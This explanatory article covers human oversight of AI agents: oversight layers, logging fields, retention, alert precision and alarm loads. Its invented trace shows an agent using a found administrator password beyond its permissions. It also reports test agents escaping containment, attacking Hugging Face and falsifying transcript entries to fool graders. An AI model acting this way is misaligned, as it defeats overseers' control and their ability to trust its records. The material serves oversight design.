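# Human oversight of AI systems through dashboards, alerts and shared logs

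## How a team oversees an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Sometimes a person reviews the output directly, as a doctor does with a scan that software has already marked up. At other times people monitor the system through logs, alerts and dashboards. Several people usually share the work, and none of them sees everything. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems, but having overseers does not guarantee that they will catch many problems.

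### Who watches what

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital where an AI tool checks CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull. The tool highlights suspect regions, estimates the probability of bleeding and can move urgent-looking scans up the queue. The radiologist on duty reads each scan alongside the tool's output, which they can accept, ignore or override. A senior radiologist audits past decisions, and a clinical safety officer monitors drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance as scanners, patients or software change.

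The radiologist knows her patient well enough to see that the tool has mistaken a harmless calcification for blood. She has no good way to see that such mistakes have doubled since the last software update, because colleagues on other shifts saw most of them. The safety officer can see the doubling, but only as a number, and Gaube and colleagues warn that adding cases up can mask clinically important errors. Some faults are hard to notice in the reading room. If an image never reaches the tool's server, no flag appears, and a radiologist who relies on the tool to sort her queue may assume it found nothing urgent. Anyone comparing the number of scans taken with the number processed would spot the fault quickly.

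All three are overseers, people whose job includes watching an AI system and stepping in when needed. At a distance, they depend on the log, a time-stamped record of events that others can read later. A log entry for one scan might hold the time the images arrived, the tool's score, and whether the radiologist agreed with it. An automated monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads logs and flags suspicious events. In the hospital, it could be a simple rule that flags any signed report that contradicts a confident score. The monitor then sends a person a message, called an alert. A dashboard is a screen that sums up many events as counts, rates and trends, and the safety officer learns about drift mostly from it.

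An alert concerns the tool itself, while the flag that the tool puts on a scan concerns the patient ("suspected haemorrhage"). Both can be wrong. A monitor's error is called a miss when it fails to flag a bad event and a false alarm when it flags a harmless one.

The head-scan tool does one job per scan and stops. An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or browsing, to finish a task. A trace is the ordered log of one agent run, including its instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results. The closest equivalent in radiology is the case replay, which lets an auditor step through the tool's output for one patient and the radiologist's response.

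### What counts as oversight

Gaube and colleagues give a working definition of oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Under this definition, oversight is deliberate, meaning that somebody assigns the role and trains the person who fills it. A nurse who happens to notice an odd report is therefore not providing oversight. The work is often distributed across people, ranks and organisations. It consists of monitoring and intervening, which ranges from correcting one output to redesigning the system. Oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

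A hospital can have an audit schedule, a dashboard and a safety officer, and still have ineffective oversight if patients come to harm as often as before. Overseers can also cause harm by overriding a tool that was right. For this reason, the most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues describe, called synergy, requires the person and machine together to do better than either would alone. Easier standards require that the person spots errors, or merely that the person can take over when the system reaches its limits.

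*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a seminar on the subject. In one talk, the speakers said that an effective overseer needs sufficient control over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. A safety officer who sees the tool drifting but cannot get anyone to switch it off lacks control. A radiologist who has full authority to override the tool but only thirty seconds per scan may lack access to the facts. The seminar also used the common distinction between a human in the loop, who approves each output, and a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. The radiologist is an example of the first and the safety officer of the second.

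Gaube and colleagues sort the work into at least three layers, and fill them in for the head-scan tool roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who | What they look at | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist reading the scan | One scan and the tool's output for it | Continuously, during clinical work | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Error patterns, clusters of overrides and alert rates across many scans | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Retrain or recalibrate the tool, restrict it, suspend it |
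| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audit findings, notices of harm, reports from the other layers | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Mandate retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

The compliance row lists periodic audits and incident notices, but under the same paper's general definition, compliance officers monitor in real time. The row seems more realistic.

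The layers depend on each other. A radiologist who meets the same error for the third time this week can fix three reports but cannot retrain the model. She has to escalate the concern, which means passing it to someone with more authority or different knowledge. People working in the systemic layer can find a cluster of radiologists' overrides only if they are in the log. One person can hold roles in more than one layer.

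The framework is best read as a careful way to describe an oversight arrangement, and it offers little evidence of whether the arrangement works. Its developers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans by filling in a template for each. This revealed problems, such as two overseers in the hiring case who might each leave a decision to the other. But the developers did not measure whether harm fell, even though that is the test in their own definition.

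### From event to action

For oversight at a distance, an error has to travel some way before anybody does anything about it:

event → record → signal → display → person → decision → action

Suppose that after a scanner upgrade the tool starts giving low scores to scans with small bleeds. The bad score is the event, and the log has to record it along with the radiologist's contrary finding. A monitor has to pick the mismatch out of thousands of ordinary entries, which makes it a signal, and the signal has to appear on a screen that somebody uses. The safety officer has to notice it, judge that it is drift and not a run of odd patients, and decide that it warrants a response. Finally, someone with the authority has to suspend the tool for the affected scans. Gaube and colleagues group the conditions for success in a similar way. For monitoring, the information must be available, and people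 must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervening, they must be able to act, and a workable action must exist.

There are six links (the arrows), and six good links can make a poor chain. If each passes 90% of errors, and they fail independently, then the share of errors that ends in action is

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

Nearly half the errors are lost across the six links, even though whoever runs each link could fairly report passing on 90% of the errors that reach it. Perfecting one link would raise the share that gets all the way through only from 53% to 59%. Getting 90% of errors through would require each link to pass on about 98.3%.

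The 53% figure assumes that the six links fail independently. If they all lose the same errors, the chain passes along 90% of errors. If each link loses different errors, it passes along only 40%. Subtle errors probably leave a fainter record and are easier for a tired reader to skip, so many chains may pass along somewhat more than 53%. But the errors they lose would then always be of the same kind, which makes the higher rate less reassuring.

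A second chain of oversight, such as an audit that runs alongside the daily review, would catch more errors. If each chain catches 53% of errors and the two are independent, together they would catch 78%. If both start from the same log, they would catch 75%, and adding more readers could not raise that above 90%, because the log contains only 90% of the errors.

### Where the ideas come from

Most of this predates AI, because engineers met the same problem when computers took over the moment-to-moment control of machines and left people to supervise the computers. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how operators steer underwater vehicles and manipulators that do part of the job by themselves. The human role is called supervisory control, by analogy with an office where a supervisor gives general directives and staff turn them into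 detailed actions, then report back in summary.

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result. Sheridan, in *Automation*, counts diagnosing the problem as a separate step. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once. Their recommendations closely resemble a specification for a modern dashboard with alerts. The system should supply only the information needed for a decision, present it in the most understandable form, call attention to failures, and suggest what might be done. They also warn that keeping the levels of a system separate is efficient in normal operation but makes it very hard to work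 out what is going on when conditions are abnormal.

Control rooms already divided the labour this way, with machines responding first to clear emergencies and people handling ambiguous problems. In a nuclear plant, Sheridan and Hennessy note, extreme abnormalities trigger the emergency safeguards electronically. The operators do the follow-up and handle less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

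*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case that human oversight of automation undermines itself. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and a feel for the current state of the process. Operators on manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do so and acts on very little information.

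Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. One traditional fix was to make operators write a log by hand, but she observed that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

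Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the operator may have no meaningful way to check the computer. The plant's owners installed it because it decides better and faster than he does. He cannot recheck its decisions in real time, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for making those decisions, it is unclear what his verdict is worth. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Automatic control also tends to hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

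*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies of process plants and flight decks, with no new experiment, and it applies to some AI systems more than others. The radiologist can read a head scan without the tool, so she has independent grounds for disagreeing with it. The argument applies more strongly where the system is better than its checker, or much faster. Reviewing decisions afterwards relieves the time pressure but does not help a reviewer who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one. Within those limits, the paper has aged well. According to Langer and colleagues, Miller and Sonenberg argued at the 2025 seminar that many of the "new" problems of overseeing AI are not so new.

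### What long-running agents change

Agents make oversight harder because they produce more events than anyone can read and keep acting when nobody is on duty. In a modest hypothetical example, fifty agents that each act once every ten seconds, day and night, produce 432,000 actions a day. A person who reads one log entry every five seconds for eight hours, without a break, gets through 5,760, or 1.3%. Two thirds of the actions happen outside that person's shift.

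*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a shift from commanding agents to supervising them, in which the main problem becomes deciding which agents deserve scrutiny. Usage data from the company Anthropic are consistent with this. In the longest sessions of its coding agent Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping rose within three months from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The extreme values fell somewhat after mid-January 2026, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a larger and more varied group of users and a change in the kind of projects after the holidays. Experienced users let more actions through without individual approval but interrupted the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*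 adds that they interrupted when something seemed unusual. They had moved from being "in the loop", where a person approves each action, to being "on the loop", where a person monitors the agent and steps in when needed. This kind of oversight works only as long as unusual behavior is visible and someone is watching for it.

People still supervise many agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison in which a system's accuracy was a poor predictor of the human effort it would need. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review on 39.2% of its work and the other on 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand tasks.

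When people have more to review than they can handle, oversight can fail without anyone noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. People approve by reflex, trust the output too readily, disengage, and in time lose the skills the job needs. Most of these resemble problems that Bainbridge described in earlier work on automation. All of them can develop long before a failure gets through, so a clean record is weak evidence that the oversight works.

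Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits on agents and planned tasks with them beforehand, monitored them as they ran, and reviewed the results afterwards. They aimed for efficient oversight and did not expect it to be perfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, substituting a quick automated check for a judgment about whether it was right. Interviews cannot show how many errors they missed by doing this.

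The radiologist has the scan itself, so she may still see a bleed that the tool missed, even if the log doesn't record the error. These developers often have no equivalent. Someone who comes in each morning to check an agent's overnight work has the finished product and the trace, but must rely mainly on the log to learn what the agent tried and which systems it touched.

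## What to record in the logs, and what logs can prove

A log can show what an agent did, why, and whether anyone had allowed it, but only if the log has the right fields and the agent could not have falsified them.

### The fields of an agent's log

Suppose an engineer at the hospital, M. Okafor, asks an agent to find out why fourteen head scans never reached the detection tool's server. The trace below is invented and much shortened. Every entry would also carry the same identifier, such as T-4821, so readers can find everything that followed from the request.

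| No. | Time | Run | Entry | Account used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10:04 | A | Start. Okafor's request: "Find out why 14 scans are missing." Model version and standing instructions attached | Agent, read-only |
| 2 | 02:10:09 | A | Reasoning: "Compare the scanner's list with the server's list." | None |
| 3 | 02:10:12 | A | Tool call: compare the two lists. Result: 14 scans sent, none received | Agent, read-only |
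| 4 | 02:10:31 | A | Starts child run B: "Check the transfer service." | Agent, read-only |
| 5 | 02:10:40 | B | Tool call: read the settings file. Result: the settings, including an administrator's password | Agent, read-only |
| 6 | 02:10:55 | B | Tool call: restart the transfer service. Result: success | Administrator |

Okafor asked for a diagnosis, but the agent came across a password and used it to restart a service, which its own account wasn't permitted to do. The restart may well have fixed the problem, and a morning summary might mention only that scans are arriving again. The restart would look like routine maintenance if entry 6 didn't record which account was used, and without the result in entry 5, nobody could tell how the agent got administrator rights.

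The closest thing to a standard for such records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for the data software records about its own operation. A span is the record of one operation, with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for creating and running an agent, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the agent's tool calls, among other things. In the table, "opt-in" means that the field stays empty unless the team turns it on.

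| Field | What a reader can learn from it | Treatment in OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the run | Whose task it was, and whom to ask about it | No field in the agent or tool lists |
| Model and agent version | Whether a change in behaviour followed a change in the system | Included where available |
| Instructions | Whether somebody told the agent to do this | Opt-in |
| Reasoning text | Why the agent took the step, in its own words | No field of its own; the model's output messages are opt-in |
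| Tool calls | What the agent did and what came back | Tool name recommended; arguments and results opt-in |
| Permissions used | Whether the agent was entitled to act, and under which account | No field in the agent or tool lists |
| Parent and child runs | Which run delegated the work | Links between spans in the general tracing format |
| Shared identifier | Which entries elsewhere belong to the same work | Trace identifier in the general format; conversation identifier where available |

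The conventions have separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded. A team may request a model by its general name and get whichever dated version the provider currently serves, so only the second field shows that the version has changed.

The two missing fields matter most for the invented trace, because the overstep is a mismatch between what Okafor asked for and whose rights the agent used. A team can add its own fields, but another team's software won't check for them.

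The defaults remove even more, because OpenTelemetry recommends that software leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless somebody opts in. This content is often large and sensitive. The recording add-on for OpenAI's programming library follows this recommendation, according to the software company Greptime (2026). With these defaults, entries 5 and 6 would contain only two tool names, their times and the fact that neither failed.

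Some tool calls may leave no entry at all. Applications often run tools with their own code, and OpenTelemetry relies on developers to add recording by hand wherever automatic recording doesn't reach. If a developer forgets, the gap looks the same as an agent doing nothing. Numbering the entries, as in the trace above, shows when an entry was deleted or lost on the way, but not when an entry was never written.

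The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry advises that existing recording software keep using its older version of the conventions by default, so two teams in one company can easily use different names for the same field. An automated monitor that searches for the old name would then find nothing in the new logs and raise no alarm.

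### Joining the trace to other records

A trace records the agent's tool calls and their results. The machine's host log records which programs ran, and the network log records which machines exchanged data. A security responder who sees strange traffic needs the trace to find out which task led to it. An engineer who reads a tool call that looks harmless needs the host and network logs to find out what it caused.

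The easiest way to join these records is to put the same run identifier in all of them. Where that is impossible, giving each run its own account makes the records easier to match. Suppose the fifty agents from the earlier example each act once every ten seconds, and the clocks on two machines may differ by a second either way. A connection in the network log could then belong to any of about ten actions in that two-second window if all fifty agents share one account, but usually to only one if each run has its own.

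Shared accounts made this harder in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in its technical report that many of its research workloads used the same credential for an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July, after agents had taken over the server.

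The two companies later connected their investigations by comparing identifiers by hand. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. Neither company's evidence showed on its own that the attacker was an AI system under test at another firm.

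The same split can exist inside one organisation when the AI team keeps the traces and the security team keeps the network logs. Either team may delete its records before the other knows they matter. The teams may also lack the right to read each other's records, so a search that would take a few minutes requires a formal request. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a similar problem for a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, where several parties hold the data and do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common trace format that would include the model, the tools and the data accessed.

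### How much to keep, for how long, and who may read it

The storage needed for the fifty agents' 432,000 daily actions depends on what each log entry includes. The estimates below assume that an entry takes up 1 kilobyte if it records only the bare facts of an action, and 10 kilobytes if it also includes reasoning, arguments and results. They also assume that each run has 100 actions.

| What the log holds | Per day | Per year |
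|---|---|---|
| Bare facts only | 0.43 GB | 0.16 TB |
| Full content, each piece stored once | 4.3 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Full content, with the whole history repeated at every step | 218 GB | 80 TB |

The last row describes an easy mistake. A language model usually receives the conversation so far each time it takes a step, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds that whole history. If each of $n$ steps adds $c$ kilobytes, storing the history every time takes

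$$c\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = c\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

kilobytes per run, compared with $cn$ for storing each piece once. For 100 steps the ratio is 50.5.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that retaining and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes too expensive to be practical. For a team of this size, the cost is mostly in the processing. Storing one copy of a year's full content costs about $32 a month, assuming two cents per gigabyte per month. Having a language model read a single day of it, about 1.1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), would cost about $1,100 at an assumed dollar per million tokens. Storage would also be a significant cost for a company with fifty thousand agents or a team that uses an expensive log-search service.

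Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more monitoring where the stakes are higher, and point to network security, where engineers coped with volume by recording, for instance, one packet in every thousand. That works for measuring traffic. It works badly for rare misconduct. If a log keeps each action with probability 1/1000, the chance that it holds at least one of the twenty actions in a break-in is

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 0.02.$$

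Sampling whole runs is better for reviewers because each run is complete, but 99.9% of bad runs still go unrecorded. A team that can afford the storage should therefore record everything and sample only what it reads, so that it can go back to a stored run if it becomes suspicious. Ranking systems by risk has a related weakness, because somebody has to guess in advance where trouble will start. At OpenAI it started in a server for software packages, which a risk ranking could easily have put near the bottom.

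By default, OpenTelemetry records no content. A team can instead put the content in the log entries, or store it elsewhere and keep only a reference in the log. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, partly because the content can then have its own access rules. It also recommends uploading the content whether or not the log entry is sampled. It has not yet documented a common way to write the reference, so each team has to design its own and make sure it still works a year later.

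Laws set minimum retention periods for some systems, but overseers also need to consider how long a problem could go undiscovered. According to OpenAI, an agent left a note for other agents on the package server on 12 May, and the company found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, 69 days later. If logs had been deleted after 30 days, the record of that note would have been gone by then. Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI took the compromised server offline in early July, it preserved the storage, as any team should before rebuilding a machine.

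Longer retention makes privacy harder to protect. The hospital's traces could contain patients' names, and entry 5 contains a working password, so anyone who can read the log can gain administrator access. One remedy is to replace each password with a keyed hash, a code that a program computes from the password and a secret key. Readers can still see that the same password appears in two places, but they can't use it. For other content, the on-call engineer might see times, tools and accounts immediately, but have to give a reason, which the system records, before opening the full text. This would delay an engineer working at three in the morning, so somebody on each shift needs the right to open the text without waiting for approval.

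### What investigators could establish from OpenAI's logs

The Hugging Face case gave outsiders a rare chance to work with such records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the three investigators say that the text discloses any removal important to the conclusions.

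They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts (traces, in this report's terms). The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of about 6,000 files, so a dashboard that counted entries would have overstated how much the agents communicated many times over.

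The investigators' first set held about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way provides little evidence about agents that used the board without attacking. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board at all and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues expanded and revised their report significantly as the data improved.

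The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which would have taken only a few bytes each to record. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these times within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them. Any order their account gives for individual actions in the transcripts depends on those estimates. Entries on the message board had their own timestamps.

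They had two records of the same events, the board and the transcripts, so they could estimate how much was missing, which would have been very hard with the transcripts alone. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it, because many had gaps or ended early. If the second figure rests on those 100 messages alone, its sampling error is about six percentage points either way. The check covers only activity that involved the board, and agents also communicated in other places, though probably much less.

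Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used an estimated $400,000 worth of computing credits. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to rely heavily on the agents' analyses, and they did not notice some errors for a while. The analyses also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript was being read, which may have made the published anecdotes too charitable.

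GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, as the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but said they might have missed some. They judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but that the investigation would have been infeasible without it.

These limits affect some findings more than others. Anyone with the data can check the counts of messages and participants with an ordinary search. Claims about why agents joined the attack are less reliable, because they depend on the agents' own reasoning text and often on another model's summary of it.

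### Whether the agents falsified the record

At least 20% of the agents in the set showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They believed that an automated grader would read the transcripts to check for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no such grader, so believing that the log would affect their score was enough to give the agents a motive.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In those places, the transcript did not match what had happened. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. Subtler falsification would be harder to find, so 7% is best read as a minimum.

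OpenAI's account is more reassuring. It acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Both accounts could be true if the investigators' transcripts came from a different store than those logs, but neither report establishes whether they did. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to verify its claims.

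The investigators' finding is more specific and includes a count and an example, so an overseer should assume that a trace can contain false entries. Both accounts, however, describe the tampering as aimed at automated graders, with little or no sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues also saw no agent succeed in erasing entries from the transcripts they received, although they could not rule it out.

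### Keeping the agent away from the record

The monitored agent must not be able to write to the record. A program outside the agent's reach should create each entry and immediately send it to storage the agent has no access to. Some of OpenAI's agents found that they could edit log files in their own working environment, and correctly inferred that those files were not the authoritative copy. Keeping that copy elsewhere protected existing entries, but it could not prevent an entry from being false when it arrived.

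A common technical safeguard has the same limit. In a hash chain, each entry $e_i$ gets a code computed from the entry and the code before it,

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $H$ is a function for which nobody can practically find two inputs with the same output. Changing an old entry changes its code and every later one, so a reader who has kept a recent code somewhere safe can detect the change. But a false entry gets a perfectly valid code if it was false from the start.

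Catching that kind of entry requires a second record, kept by the system the agent acted on. In the invented trace, the transfer service should log the restart itself, including the account that ordered it. If the agent's trace showed a harmless query at 02:10:55 and the service recorded a restart, the mismatch would expose the false entry. The agent must also be unable to alter the second record. OpenAI reports that agents gained full control of some of the machines they ran on. Once an agent has that control, the machine's own log is suspect, but records made by network equipment elsewhere would still be usable.

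Reasoning text is an unavoidable exception, because the agent has to write it. The log can prove that the agent produced the text at a given time, but not that the text is true or complete. The text may also influence its reader, and a language model that tends to side with the agent is a poor judge of the agent's excuses. A monitor should therefore check the tool calls against outside records before considering the agent's explanation.

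## Setting alerts that people can keep up with

Even a complete and accurate log holds far more runs than a team can read, so an automated monitor has to pick out the few that a person should see. When bad runs are rare, most alerts from even a good monitor will be false.

### Why most alerts are false

The base rate is the share of all events that are truly bad, before any alert. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a truly bad event. If $p$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of bad events that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, then

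$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a company's agents complete 200,000 runs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad. The monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 19 of the 20 bad runs and about 2,000 of the 199,980 harmless ones. Only 0.9% of these roughly 2,019 alerts are for bad runs, a figure known as the monitor's precision. At ten minutes per alert, reading them all takes 336 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 42 reviewers.

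Catching the last bad run would hardly change this. For half the alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 10,500, instead of one in 100. A precision figure can't be interpreted without the base rate, because a developer who tested the same monitor on 100 bad runs and 100 harmless ones would get 95 true alerts and one false one, a precision of 99%.

### Adding a second filter

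Suppose a slower and more expensive program rereads only the flagged runs, and passes on 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. About 57 alerts would remain, 17 of them true, and one person could read them all in under ten hours. But the filter would also cause reviewers to miss about two more bad runs each day, and they would have to read about 1,000 of the alerts it closed to find one.

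The saving depends on the filter removing 98% of the harmless runs that the monitor flagged, and a team can't tell whether it will by testing the filter on ordinary runs. The flagged runs tend to be unusual, such as one where an agent has a legitimate reason to handle passwords, and a second language model reading the same trace may well make the same mistake.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Reading time |
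|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 19 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| Filter passes 2% of the monitor's false alarms | 17 | 40 | 30% | 9.5 hours |
| Filter passes 20% of them | 17 | 400 | 4% | 70 hours |
| Filter passes all of them | 17 | 2,000 | 0.8% | 336 hours |

The last row is possible even for a filter that wrongly flags only 2% of harmless runs overall, because those 4,000 runs a day could include all 2,000 of the monitor's false alarms.

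Shared misses do less harm in this arrangement, because a person sees a bad run only if the monitor flags it and the filter keeps it. If the filter would have dropped the run that the monitor misses, the team loses two bad runs a day instead of three. Shared misses do much more harm when either program can raise an alert alone. Programs that catch 95% and 90% of bad runs would together catch 99.5% if their misses were independent, but only 95% if the weaker program also missed every run that the stronger one missed.

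A team should test an alert filter on real alerts from its monitor. It should also give the filter evidence that the monitor lacked, such as host and network logs, because reviewing the same trace again is much less useful.

### Where to set the threshold

Many monitors give each run a score, and the team chooses how high the score must be to trigger an alert. The choice depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $q$ be the probability that a run is bad, given its score, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm, and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. An alert is worth raising when the expected cost of staying silent is higher:

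$$q\,C_M > (1-q)\,C_F, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

The likelihood ratio $L$ is how many times more common that score is among bad runs than among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the run is bad are the odds before anyone saw the score, multiplied by this ratio:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = L\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Putting the two together gives the rule. Raise an alert when

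$$L > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

In the example, a flag is 95 times as common among bad runs as among harmless ones, and $(1-p)/p$ is 9,999. An alert is therefore worth reading if a miss does more than about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, a miss has to be worse than losing 17.5 hours of it. A break-in or a leak of patient records would be far worse than that, so by this rule reviewers should read all 2,019 alerts, even though fewer than 1% of them point to bad runs. A company that can't spare 42 reviewers needs a better filter or fewer unsupervised runs. If it only raised the threshold until the queue looked manageable, it would miss bad runs whose harm outweighs the reviewing time saved.

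The rule assumes that reviewers recognise a true alert when they open it. If they recognise only half of the bad runs they open, opening a true alert does half as much good on average, and the threshold should double. Each false alarm also takes time from the other alerts in the queue, so false alarms do more harm as the load rises, whereas the rule treats that harm as fixed. If all misses do about the same harm, a team with a fixed number of hours can rank its alerts by likelihood ratio and read from the top.

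### How many alerts a person can handle

Factories and power stations have had decades to work out how many alarms an operator can handle. The main guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually known as EEMUA 191 and published by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The first edition came out in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, according to the engineering company ABB. ABB lists EEMUA's limits as less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and under ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, with only 5% of alarms given high priority. The 5% figure is a useful hint for AI teams about how few alerts should page somebody, meaning demand an answer at any hour.

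These limits are rules of thumb. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the committees based their targets largely on member companies' practical experience, and judged that an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term.

Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. The average power operator therefore received about 14 alarms every ten minutes, day and night. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", a rate too high for the operator to manage effectively. The recommended average is achievable, though. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals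 met it in normal operation.

Without its filter, the monitor in the example produces alerts at almost exactly the power industry's rate. But even one alert per ten minutes would be too many for a reviewer who needs ten minutes to read each one, because she would have no time for other work and any burst would leave her behind for the rest of the shift.

A standard queueing formula shows how quickly the delay grows. If alerts arrive at random, reading times vary widely around an average of ten minutes, and one reviewer is busy for a share $\rho$ of her time, the average wait before she opens an alert is

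$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times 10 \text{ minutes}.$$

An alert waits ten minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, 40 minutes at 80%, and over three hours at 95%. A team that wants alerts opened within 15 minutes on average must keep its reviewer free of alerts for at least 40% of the shift. The company would meet this standard for its 57 filtered alerts with one reviewer on each of three shifts, since each would be busy about 40% of the time. If a manager saw the spare hours as waste and cut a shift, the delay would grow considerably.

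After too many alerts, especially false ones, people tend to stop responding properly, even to the alerts they open. This is called alert fatigue. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an earlier alert produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The developers of its replacement chose a threshold meant to avoid alert fatigue, and accepted that it caught 76% of cases instead of their goal of 80%.

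That trade can help people catch more errors. Suppose reviewers who face 2,019 alerts a day start skimming and recognise only half of the 19 bad runs among them, so they catch nine or ten. If reviewers with 57 alerts read carefully and recognise 90% of the 17 bad runs, they catch 15, even though the filter removed two. These recognition rates are invented, and a team would have to measure its own. Cutting alerts almost to zero can also make reviewers miss errors, because attention lapses when hardly anything happens.

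### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

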